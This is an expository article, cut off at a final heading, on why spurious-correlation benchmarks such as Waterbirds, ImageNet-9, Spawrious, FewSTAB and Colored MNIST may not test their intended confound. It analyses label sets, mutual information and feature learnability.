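# How spurious-correlation benchmarks fail to test the intended confound

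## What a spurious-correlation benchmark is meant to measure

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a class and an input feature that has nothing to do with what makes an input belong to that class. Photographs of cows mostly show grass and photographs of camels mostly show sand, so a classifier can tell the two apart fairly well from the background alone. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of disease. Such a model scores well while the correlation holds, but it can fail badly at a hospital where the correlation is absent.

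A spurious-correlation benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule for detecting this kind of failure in advance. Its designers plant or select a misleading cue, run a model, and count the errors on examples where the cue points to the wrong class. They then infer from those errors that the model relies on the cue. This inference can be wrong in several ways even when every number is correct. Waterbirds, a popular image benchmark, is simple enough to show both the inference and what it depends on.

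### How Waterbirds is built

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two existing datasets. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) supplied bird photographs, each with a species name and a mask marking the bird's pixels, and Places supplied the scenery. The researchers labeled seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few others) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Some copies of the labels depart from this rule. For example, a species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the Western Meadowlark under "water". The researchers then cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf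 forest).

They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land in the training set, and split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. The paper reports 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts for all the groups. The last column below gives the test error in each group after ordinary training. These figures come from the slides in which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) presented the work, and they match the paper's results for a pretrained ResNet50, a standard image network.

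| Group | Training images | Test images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 0.4% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 21% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 5% |

### The basic terms

The intended feature is the property that defines the class and that the model should use, here the bird's bill, feet, plumage and overall appearance. The confound is the attribute that the designers correlate with the class but want models to ignore, here the background. Much of the literature calls it the spurious attribute. A group is the set of examples that share one class and one value of the confound, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups.

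A shortcut is any unintended signal that a particular model uses to predict the label. It may differ from the confound, which is part of the dataset's design. If the masks happened to be rougher for waterbirds, and a model relied on the ragged edges of the cut-outs, those edges would be a shortcut that nobody had planned, and the background might play no part in the model's errors.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all training examples, regardless of group. On Waterbirds, this strongly favors using the background, because the rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). A large network can memorize the other 240. The 2019 ResNet50 reached 100% accuracy on the training images of every group but misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land at test time.

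Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, reproduced this behaviour on synthetic data with 3,000 training points. Models large enough to fit every training point did well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups, even though the training objective gave the minority groups extra weight. When they replaced the confound with noise, large models no longer did worse than small ones on the worst group. Their explanation is that large models tend towards whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. If the confound covers most of the data and is more informative than the intended feature, that solution is to use the confound and memorize the exceptions.

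Average accuracy hides the problem, which is why these benchmarks report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of accuracy(*g*)

The model in the table has a worst-group accuracy of 60% and an average accuracy of 97.3%. Because the test set is more balanced than the training set, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues compute that average by weighting each group by its share of the training data, which puts nearly three quarters of the weight on landbirds on land. A plain average over the 5,794 test images, computed from the group errors above, is about 87%. Later papers differ on which average they report, so two "average accuracies" on Waterbirds are not always comparable. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting.

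The ERM score on Waterbirds depends heavily on the training recipe. In the 2019 experiments, ERM with a ResNet50 gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% under default settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while the weighted average stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) obtained 74.9% from a ResNet50 under ERM with their own settings. A comparison between methods therefore means little unless one team ran them all under the same conditions.

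### Trained and zero-shot benchmarks

All the scores so far come from models that learned the task from the Waterbirds training set. The designers of such a benchmark can vary the correlation. *AIM* (2025) describes two versions in common use and trains on both. The usual version has 95% agreement between class and background, and the other has 100%, so no training image breaks the pattern. When Roder and Schweighofer made a similar comparison by dropping the two minority groups from training, the worst-group accuracy of their ERM model fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. The test images were the same and only 240 training images were removed, so this is good evidence that the correlation in the training set drives the errors.

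In zero-shot classification, the tester supplies the class names as text and the model chooses among them without training on the benchmark, so the 95% split has no effect. CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space, picks the class name whose representation is closest to that of the image. If the model associates gulls with the sea, it learned that association from its pretraining data, which the benchmark's designers did not choose and usually cannot inspect. *StarFT* (2025) uses Waterbirds this way to gauge how much a model already relies on spurious correlations.

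The zero-shot scores are low. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies between about 35% and 53% for four versions of CLIP. In 2026 Roder and Schweighofer measured 31.5% for a larger version (ViT-bigG-14), 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM3, and 70.6% for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Thinking when they told it to ignore the background. Without that instruction, its score dropped significantly.

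The larger CLIP model classified only 60.0% of all test images correctly, while a program that always answered "landbird" would get 77.8%. The model's errors may come as much from difficulty with the words "landbird" and "waterbird" as from the backgrounds, so the results don't establish that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than a trained ResNet50 does. The same model reached worst-group accuracies of 80% to 92% on Spawrious, a benchmark of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in its pretraining data and to the weaker link between breed and background.

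A trained benchmark tests whether a training method, given a particular correlation, produces a model that relies on it. A zero-shot benchmark provides evidence about a finished model, and whoever runs it has to establish separately that the model had a correlation to learn.

### From the score to the claim

A benchmark designer wants to show that the model gets certain images wrong because it relies on the background. Waterbirds does this by comparing errors on different backgrounds within each class. The ResNet50 misclassified 5% of waterbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. Both groups come from the same stock of cut-outs and the designers changed only the background, so the extra 35 points must come from the background. For landbirds, changing the background from land to water raises the error from 0.4% to 21%.

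A model that used only the background would get every minority-group image wrong, for a worst-group accuracy of zero, so the ResNet50 evidently used the birds as well. It had barely begun to after one pass through the data, when its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. The birds alone therefore carry enough information for this network to do much better than 60%, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the whole shortfall.

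The argument holds only under four conditions.

1. **The confound predicts the label within the label set.** The label set is the list of classes a model may choose between in a given test. With "waterbird" and "landbird" on the list, a lake in the picture favours one answer over the other. In a zero-shot test that offered only "gull" and "pelican" it would favour neither, since both birds live near water. When this condition fails, a model that relies heavily on backgrounds passes for robust, because the background never pulls it towards a wrong answer.

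2. **The model can read the confound and gains by using it.** Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, who rated Waterbirds among the most valid of the benchmarks they compared, argue that the strength of the correlation is only one of three factors. The other two are how easily the model can learn the confound and how easily it can learn the class. Their extreme case is a greyscale model on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label: the correlation is there in the data, and the model has no means of exploiting it. They also built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, where a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network could not identify the continent better than chance. A readable confound may go unused too, if the intended feature is so easy that the confound adds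 nothing. When this condition fails, the designers credit a model with resisting a temptation it never faced.

3. **The test set penalizes use of the confound.** On a test set with the same 95% split as the training data, a model that used only the background would score 95%. On the actual test set it scores 50% overall and zero in the worst group. The even split also makes the worst-group figure more precise. At 95%, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would appear on land, and an accuracy near 60% would carry a standard error of about 6 points; with 642 images the standard error is about 2. When this condition fails, a high score passes for recognition of birds although recognition of forests would have earned it.

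4. **The groups differ in nothing else that matters.** Any other difference between classes or groups that affects predictions is an unintended signal. In their synthetic data, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues could guarantee that the groups differed only in class and confound, and they warn that real groups can differ in other ways, for instance in how many wrong labels they contain. The difficulty of the individual photographs matters as well. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), which trains classifiers on selected subsets of Waterbirds, the researchers held the number of images from each group fixed and varied only which images they took. Difficult examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.2% and easy ones 64.0%, a gap of almost 12 points with no change in how often class and background agreed. When this condition fails, designers blame the background for errors that hard photographs or bad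 labels caused, or, if the minority groups happen to contain the easier images, they overlook a reliance that is really there.

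## Choosing the classes so that the confound predicts the label

Waterbirds meets the first of the four conditions by construction, because it gives each class its own kind of background. Designers who collect natural photographs or reuse the classes of an older dataset have to check that the backgrounds distinguish the classes, which only requires counting the images of each class on each kind of background.

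### Two measures of what the background predicts

Let Y be the label and A the confound, and let p(y,a) be the share of images that have class y and background a. The mutual information between the two is

I(Y;A) = Σ p(y,a) log₂ [ p(y,a) / (p(y) p(a)) ] = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, before anyone looks at the image. Two equally frequent classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the background is known. I(Y;A) ranges from zero, when every class has the same mix of backgrounds, to H(Y), when the background determines the class.

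The second measure is the accuracy that a background-only guess gains over always naming the commonest class:

gain = Σ over a of max over y of p(y,a) − max over y of p(y)

The first term is the accuracy of a guesser that sees only the background and picks the most frequent class for that background. In the Waterbirds training set, this guesser is right 95.0% of the time, and always answering "landbird" is right 76.8% of the time, so the gain is 18 percentage points. The mutual information between background and label, computed from the same four counts, is 0.54 bits out of a label entropy of 0.78 bits.

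I(Y;A) measures the incentive to learn the background, because it is the amount by which the background alone can lower cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimize. Cross-entropy penalizes misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers, so the background can lower it without changing the best guess. The accuracy gain reflects an association only where it changes the best guess.

### An example with four animals

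Suppose that polar bears and arctic foxes always appear on snow, that camels and lizards always appear on sand, and that a dataset has the same number of images of each animal. The designer can still choose which animals to include and which to merge into one class.

| Label set | H(Y) | I(Y;A) | Always naming the commonest class | Background-only guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear, fox | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
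| Bear, camel | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| Bear, fox, camel | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits | 33% | 67% |
| All four | 2 bits | 1 bit | 25% | 50% |
| Mammal, reptile | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 75% | 75% |
| Bear or fox, camel or lizard | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |

If the classes are bears and foxes, and every training picture shows snow, the background doesn't help a model tell them apart. If the bears are then moved onto sand for testing, nothing the model learned about backgrounds would lead it to label them foxes. If the classes are bears on snow and camels on sand, the background identifies the animal every time. With all four animals, two on each background, the background narrows the choice from four to two. This provides 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the animal, so a guess based only on the background is right half the time instead of a quarter.

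When the classes are mammals and reptiles, the background carries information about the label but doesn't improve the accuracy of the best guess. Three quarters of the images show mammals, so the label entropy is 0.81 bits. On snow every animal is a mammal, so no uncertainty remains. On sand, half the images show camels and half show lizards, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(Y;A) is 0.31 bits. But guessing from the background alone is right 75% of the time, the same as always answering "mammal". A designer who checked only this accuracy would conclude that the background is useless. A network can still lower its loss by learning that snow means mammal, and testing it on images of lizards on snow would reveal this.

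### Merging classes and dropping them

Merging classes can only lower I(Y;A) or leave it as it was. Write Y′ for the merged label. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(Y;A) = I(Y′;A) + I(Y;A|Y′)

The last term is the information that the background carries about an image's original class once its merged class is known. It cannot be negative, so I(Y′;A) cannot exceed I(Y;A). Merging the bear with the fox and the camel with the lizard loses no information, because the animals in each merged class share a background, but merging the bear with the camel and the fox with the lizard loses the whole bit, because each merged class is half on snow and half on sand.

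Designers often merge classes for reasons unrelated to the confound. HANS, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single answer. After a merge, the old value of I(Y;A) is only an upper limit, so the designer has to compute it again. The accuracy gain can't replace this calculation because a merge can increase the gain without increasing I(Y;A). For example, merging the four animals into snow animals and sand animals raises the gain from 25 to 50 points, though the background carries 1 bit in both cases.

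Dropping a class also removes its images, which can raise or lower I(Y;A). With the bear, fox and camel classes, I(Y;A) is 0.92 bits. It rises to 1 bit without the fox and falls to zero without the camel. A class dropped for having too few photographs may be the only one that made the background informative about the label.

I(Y;A) computed over all the classes can also hide pairs of classes that the background doesn't distinguish. The four animals make six pairs, of which four have 1 bit and two (bear with fox, camel with lizard) have none. Confusions within those two pairs give no evidence about whether the model relies on the background, so a designer should compute I(Y;A) for each pair of classes and also examine the model's errors pair by pair.

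### When nobody has labelled the backgrounds

Natural photographs rarely come with a tag such as "snow", and a background contains more than any one tag could record. Designers can still estimate a lower bound on I(Y;A) with a single-signal baseline, a model that sees only the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this for ImageNet. They grouped 370 of its 1,000 classes into nine coarse ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9. They chose coarse classes because too few images had the bounding boxes they needed to separate object from background. They then had to test whether the backgrounds distinguished the nine classes.

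The backgrounds did distinguish the classes. Networks trained on images with the object blacked out, or covered by a tiled strip of its surroundings, reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, where chance was 11%. Networks trained on whole photographs scored between 41.5% and 45.7% on the tiled images.

Such an accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y;A). By Fano's inequality, if a classifier predicts Y from A with error rate e among K classes, then H(Y|A) is at most h(e) + e log₂(K−1), where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For 45.7% accuracy among nine equally frequent classes, I(Y;A) is therefore at least half a bit, out of a label entropy of 3.17 bits. The true value may be much higher, since a classifier that predicted the label better from the background would raise the bound.

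Some of that information came from the objects. A box that hides a fish differs in size from a box that hides an insect, and the covered area remained recognizable. To measure this effect, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained on objects against black, which had never seen scenery, and tested it on the background-only images. It scored about 23%, twice the 11% expected by chance. A network trained on objects with shuffled backgrounds scored about 15%. A background-only score of 45% is therefore strong evidence that the scenery predicts the class, but the scenery doesn't account for all of the excess over chance.

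To test separately whether a model uses the background when the object is in view, the team cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds in two ways. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class. Both versions contain cut-and-paste artefacts, so comparing them isolates the effect of a matching background better than comparing either with the original photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes fell from 89.9% on Mixed-Same to 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a drop of 14.3 points. Across five architectures, the drop ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points.

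Networks trained on all of ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, dropped less, by 6.0 to 13.6 points. Finer classes reduced the drop only slightly when the researchers trained on 144 subclasses, 16 for each coarse class, and merged them step by step. With the finest classes, the drop was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with the coarsest. The background may carry little information about a dog's breed, because terriers and spaniels stand in the same living rooms, but by the chain rule it still carries as much information as before about whether the image shows a dog or a fish. Quadrupling the amount of training data also barely changed the drop, and the researchers left open why the ImageNet-trained networks did better.

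Setting I(Y;A) close to zero in the training data worked far better. The network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background is random, scored 17.3 points higher on the Mixed-Rand test than its counterpart trained on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across all the test versions that kept the object, so it hardly relied on the background.

The ImageNet-9 figures also show that a background-only score does not measure how much a model relies on the background. Among the networks trained on the full ImageNet, a small MobileNet classified 15.7% of the tiled backgrounds correctly and lost 13.6 points of accuracy when the backgrounds were random. A Wide-ResNet classified more of the tiled backgrounds correctly, 20.7%, but lost only 8.7 points. A designer can use the background-only score to check that the backgrounds contain a signal to exploit, but needs the drop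 in accuracy to measure how much a given model exploits it.

These results are for networks from 2020. The images are still in use, although ImageNet-9 has since failed a validity audit. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image of the same object, which keeps the object's pixels, position and size fixed.

### One background for each class, or one for each pair

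With image generators, benchmark designers are not limited to the combinations of subject and background found in existing photographs. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). It has six versions of the classification task, each with two training environments, which are batches of training data with different mixes of backgrounds. A training method can compare the batches to find which correlations are unstable.

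In the three one-to-one versions, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its images in one environment and 87% in the other. Its remaining images use a background shared by all four breeds. In the three many-to-many versions, one pair of breeds shares a set of two backgrounds, and the other pair shares another set. The pairs swap sets at test time.

How well the background predicts the label depends on whether the two environments are considered separately or pooled. The figures below are calculated from the published table of backgrounds, with the two environments weighted equally. The last column gives the accuracy Lynch and colleagues reported in 2023 for a ResNet50 after standard training.

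| Version | I(Y;A) within an environment | I(Y;A) pooled | Background-only guess, pooled | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, Easy | 1.94 and 1.74 bits | 1.84 bits | 94% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one, Medium | 1.94 and 1.74 bits | 1.84 bits | 94% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one, Hard | 1.94 and 1.74 bits | 1.84 bits | 94% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, Easy | 2 and 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 83.8% |
| Many-to-many, Medium | 2 and 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 53.1% |
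| Many-to-many, Hard | 1 and 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 58.7% |

In many-to-many Easy, the first environment has every bulldog on dirt and every dachshund in the jungle, and the second has them the other way round. Within either environment the background identifies the breed perfectly. For a model that trains on the pool and does not know which environment an image came from, dirt means "bulldog or dachshund" and no more. The Medium version has the same structure. In the Hard version the two breeds share a background even within an environment, beach in the first and snow in the second, so the background never identifies more than the pair. (The paper illustrates the many-to-many design with bulldogs and dachshunds in desert and jungle, a combination that none of the three versions contains. Anyone who wants to repeat the calculation has to start from the table of backgrounds.)

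The pooled background carries almost twice as much information in the one-to-one versions, yet the network did much worse on two of the three many-to-many ones. This is probably partly because the one-to-one training data include counterexamples. About 8% of the images show the common background, where only the dog identifies the breed, and a method that compares environments can use the shift from 97% to 87% as a sign that the correlation is unstable. In the many-to-many data, the link between background set and breed pair is perfect in both environments, so the training data give no evidence that it is spurious. A method that compares environments can learn that dirt does not always indicate a bulldog, but it cannot learn from these data that dirt can also appear behind breeds other than bulldogs and dachshunds.

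That can't be the whole explanation, because many-to-many Easy and Medium have identical figures but differ by more than 30 points in accuracy. The only difference between them is which breeds are paired with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues don't explain why this matters. They tried random combinations and assigned difficulty labels based on how well a network performed after standard training. I(Y;A) shows whether the background helps predict the label in a given label set, but it doesn't predict how many errors a model will make as a result.

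The test backgrounds also need to be checked against the training data. In one-to-one Easy and Hard, each breed moves to a background that belonged to a different breed in training, so a model that used only the background would get every test image wrong. In one-to-one Medium, this is true of three breeds, but the corgis move to snow, and no dog appears on snow in that version's training data. A quarter of the test images therefore have a background that the model hasn't learned to associate with any breed. Errors on those images may come from the unfamiliar background, so they are poor evidence of a learned shortcut.

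When the test background was paired with a different breed in training, the errors tend toward that breed, as expected. On one-to-one Hard, the most common mistake after standard training was to call a dachshund a labrador. The test dachshunds stand on snow, as nearly all the labradors did in training. A wrong answer that matches the background is much better evidence that the model relies on the background than a low score is, and a confusion matrix (a count of each wrong answer for each true class) is enough to find it.

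### Which names are on the list in a zero-shot test

The designer of a zero-shot test controls only the images and the candidate names, and the names determine whether the model's associations from pretraining can show up in the results. A measurement by Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, helps explain how. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 composite scenes and compared each model's representation of a scene with the sum of its representations of the object alone and the background alone. On a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction, the average was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. Four image encoders of similar size trained without text scored between 0.66 and 0.75.

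If the representation of a scene is roughly a sum, so is the score of each candidate name:

score(name) ≈ match(name, object) + match(name, background)

The model picks the name with the highest score. If two names match the background equally well, the background adds the same amount to both and cannot affect the choice between them.

In an invented example, a model scores a photograph of a camel on snow. The camel adds 5 points to "camel", 3 to "lizard" and 2 to "polar bear". The snow adds 4 to "polar bear" and nothing to the others. If the classes are "camel" and "lizard", the model correctly predicts "camel", by 5 points to 3. If the classes are "camel" and "polar bear", it wrongly predicts "polar bear", by 6 to 5. The image, the model and its association of snow with polar bears are the same in both tests, but the association causes an error only in the second.

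An unusual background can make a model misclassify an object it would otherwise recognize only if another class in the label set fits that background better than the true class does. A benchmark that tests camels on snow, for example, needs a class for an animal that lives in snow. A large label set is likely to include one by chance, but a small one may not. This matters for CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs that comes with label sets of 1,000 and 20 classes.

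Accuracy can drop on an unusual background even if that background favours no other class, because the usual background had been helping. Suppose a blurred camel adds 3 points to "camel" and 4 to "goat", while sand adds 2 to "camel". On sand the model answers "camel", by 5 to 4. On snow, which favours neither class, it answers "goat", by 4 to 3. The model did depend on the sand to answer correctly, but snow added nothing to "goat", and the error came from the blurred camel itself.

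This reasoning also fits CLIP's high zero-shot scores on Spawrious, which Roder and Schweighofer attribute partly to the weak link between breed and background. The scores might be quite different if the list of breeds included "husky".

### Tasks that draw their classes at random

Few-shot classification falls between the trained and zero-shot cases. The model receives a support set, which contains a handful of labelled images from each of a few new classes, and then classifies a query set of other images from those classes. A "5-way 5-shot" task has five classes with five support images each. Testers normally draw the classes and images at random and average the results over many tasks.

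Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, object that such tasks leave the confound uncontrolled. One draw may give five classes with distinct settings, while another gives five that all appear on grass. Where a correlation exists, it usually holds in the query images too, since they come from the same pool, so a model that relies on it benefits.

Their alternative, FewSTAB, builds the correlation into each task. A captioning model describes every test image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes, such as "water", "green" or "man". The program assigns each of the five classes an attribute that some of its images have and others lack. All the support images of a class contain its attribute and none of the other four. The attribute therefore predicts the class perfectly within the support set, and I(Y;A) is 2.32 bits, the entropy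 of five equally frequent classes. The query images of a class lack its attribute and, where enough images exist, contain the attribute of one of the other four classes.

The team compared ten few-shot methods from 2021 or earlier on random and biased tasks. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the five classes, averaged over 3,000 tasks. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a small ImageNet subset, RFS fell from 55.7% on random tasks to 36.9% on biased ones. On the larger tieredImageNet, RENet fell from 63.5% to 30.3%. All ten methods scored lower on the biased tasks in every setting.

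An ablation on miniImageNet separates the two effects that appear in the zero-shot case. When the query images lacked the attribute of their own class, worst-class accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average. When they also contained the attribute of another class in the task, it fell by 13.3 points, so most of the drop comes from the cue for a competing class. FewSTAB also picks the query images with the fewest other common attributes, which increases the drop to 15.1 points. This step may favour unusual photographs that are harder for any model, so the extra 1.8 points are less certain to come from the planted correlation.

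The methods' ranking changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between random and biased tasks was 0.90 to 0.95 with five support images per class, and 0.96 to 1.00 with one. Zheng and colleagues interpret the lower values as new information about robustness. With ten methods and correlations this high, the amount of new information is modest, because a researcher who picked the best method on random tasks would also have picked one of the best on biased tasks.

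They also report that the drop is larger with five support images per class than with one, and explain that a single image per class cannot establish which correlation the task is about. This is reasonable, because with one image per class, any attribute that differs between the five images, including the bird's own plumage, predicts the label as perfectly as the planted attribute does. But the 1-shot scores also had little room to fall. Random guessing among five classes with 15 query images each would average about 9% on the worst class, and the methods scored only 14% to 29% on the random 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet.

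The captioner makes mistakes, and a second captioning model matched it on only 60% to 70% of the attributes in bird photographs. The methods ranked nearly the same with either captioner, so these mistakes have little effect on comparisons between methods, but they make claims about a particular attribute less reliable.

### Look-alike animals on separate backgrounds

Animals that look alike often share a habitat, so Zaazou and Thomas looked for pairs with similar bodies but different surroundings. They took two pairs of birds from the natural photographs in CounterAnimal: brambling versus bulbul, and ptarmigan versus prairie-chicken. In the training data, one bird in each pair appears only on snow and the other only on grass. The test set contains photographs of each bird on the other background, plus a fifth of the photographs with the original backgrounds, which the researchers held out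 of training.

Weighting the training loss gives the classes equal weight, so I(Y;A) is 1 bit out of a possible 1. Guessing from the background alone is always right in training, as in the bear and camel example, and always wrong on the reversed test images. The design therefore satisfies the condition on the label set as fully as a two-class task can, using unedited photographs, which have no pasted edges.

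When the confound predicts the label perfectly, the training images fit "brambling against bulbul" and "first background against second background" equally well, as in the many-to-many versions of Spawrious. A model that fails has therefore not overlooked any evidence in its training data. The test measures which of two equally good rules the model adopts, and that depends on its pretraining and architecture. On Waterbirds, raising the correlation from 95% to 100% lowered the worst-group accuracy of Zaazou and Thomas's simple classifier on a frozen CLIP model by 37 points (from 61.6% to 24.5%), much as it had lowered that of Roder and Schweighofer's ResNet50. To test whether a training method can use counterexamples, a designer has to leave some in the training data.

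Zaazou and Thomas built the pairs to test their own method, which further trains the image encoder to give an object the same representation on any background. The method raised worst-group accuracy on both pairs by more than 10 points over the unmodified encoders. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits because the sets are small.

They also ran the pairs as a zero-shot test, where the training split has no effect. On brambling against bulbul, SigLIP 2 had a worst-group accuracy of 36.3%, which their method raised to 56.7%. A score below 50% on a two-way choice means that something biases the model towards the wrong name in that group. This could be the background, but it could also be a general preference for one of the two names. A model that always answered "bulbul" would have a worst-group accuracy of zero without using the background. The accuracies of all four groups would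 separate the two explanations, because a background effect should lower accuracy for each bird on the other's background, while a name preference should lower it for one bird on both backgrounds.

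## Setting how hard the intended feature and the confound are to learn

A model may gain nothing from the confound even when I(Y;A) is high. If bears appear on snow and camels on sand, a model that recognizes the animals by their bodies makes no errors that the background could help correct. Similarly, if the confound is the colour of a digit, a model with greyscale input cannot use it.

### What the confound adds to the intended feature

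Let C be the intended feature. An ideal predictor knows the true probability of each label given everything in the image. The confound is useful to it only if

I(Y;A|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,A) > 0

The conditional mutual information I(Y;A|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,A) is how much the confound A reduces uncertainty about the label Y once the intended feature C is known. If C fully determines Y, H(Y|C) is zero, so I(Y;A|C) is also zero, however large I(Y;A) is.

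Suppose that fog hides the animal in a fifth of the bear and camel photographs but leaves the snow or sand visible. The animal's body determines the label in the clear photographs but leaves one bit of uncertainty in the foggy ones, so H(Y|C) is 0.2 bits. The background removes all of that uncertainty, so I(Y;A|C) is also 0.2 bits, and the ideal predictor uses the background whenever there is fog.

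A noisy measurement has the same effect. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider an intended and a spurious feature that each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise. The ideal predictor divides each feature by the variance of its noise and adds the results, so it has to use the spurious one. (The paper's appendix prints standard deviations in place of variances, which changes the weights but not the conclusion.) As the noise in the intended feature shrinks to zero, the weight on the spurious feature becomes negligible. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) describe a model that predicts a medical condition from its causes and its symptoms. If each carries information that the other lacks, the best model for any one hospital uses both, even if the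 link between condition and symptoms differs at another hospital.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a test in which the confound adds information by design. They gave MNIST's handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other. They flipped each label with a probability of 25%, then coloured the digit red or green based on the resulting label. The colour matches that label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Because they assigned the colours after flipping the labels, the noise weakens the link between shape and label but not the link between colour and label.

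The scores of a predictor that reads one feature perfectly and ignores the other follow directly from these percentages.

| Predictor | Training, colour 80% | Training, colour 90% | Test, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, 25% label noise | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only, 25% label noise | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only, no label noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour only, no label noise | 80% | 90% | 10% |

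With the noise, colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments combined, ten points more than shape. A predictor that reads both features gains little from shape. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, colour is right 65% of the time. The most accurate predictor therefore always follows colour, and shape affects only its confidence. Shape alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label and the two features together leave 0.51, so I(Y;A|C) is 0.30 bits.

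In 2019, a small fully connected network given standard training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, much as expected from these figures. The training score exceeds 85%, probably because the network memorized some of the exceptions. Going by the test score, if the network read the digits perfectly, it followed the shape in about one in nine of the cases where shape and colour disagreed. The same network trained on greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the theoretical 75%, so the shapes were not too difficult for it. Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is designed to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. It scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

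Removing the label noise reduces I(Y;A|C) to zero, although I(Y;A) stays at 0.39 bits. Colour still predicts the label 85% of the time, but the ideal predictor doesn't need it because shape now predicts the label every time. A designer who measured only the correlation between colour and label would see no difference between the two versions.

Between these extremes, a little label noise makes the confound informative but not decisive. With 10% label noise, shape is right 90% of the time and colour 85%, so the best guess follows shape even when the two disagree, and colour only adjusts the confidence. Colour becomes the better predictor when its error rate falls below that of shape. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) points out that, with the original 25% label noise, this happens when the colour flip rate is below 25% or above 75%, since above 75%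 each colour predicts the opposite label. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) kept label noise at 20% and raised colour noise from 10% to 30%, so that colour went from the better predictor to the worse one. Standard training generalized better as colour became less predictive.

The noise makes the scores harder to interpret because a perfect score is 75%. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) avoids this by also scoring predictions against the clean label, which is each image's label before any flip. Scored this way, a shape-only predictor gets 100% in the test environment and a colour-only predictor gets 30%.

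### Whether the noise makes the test artificial

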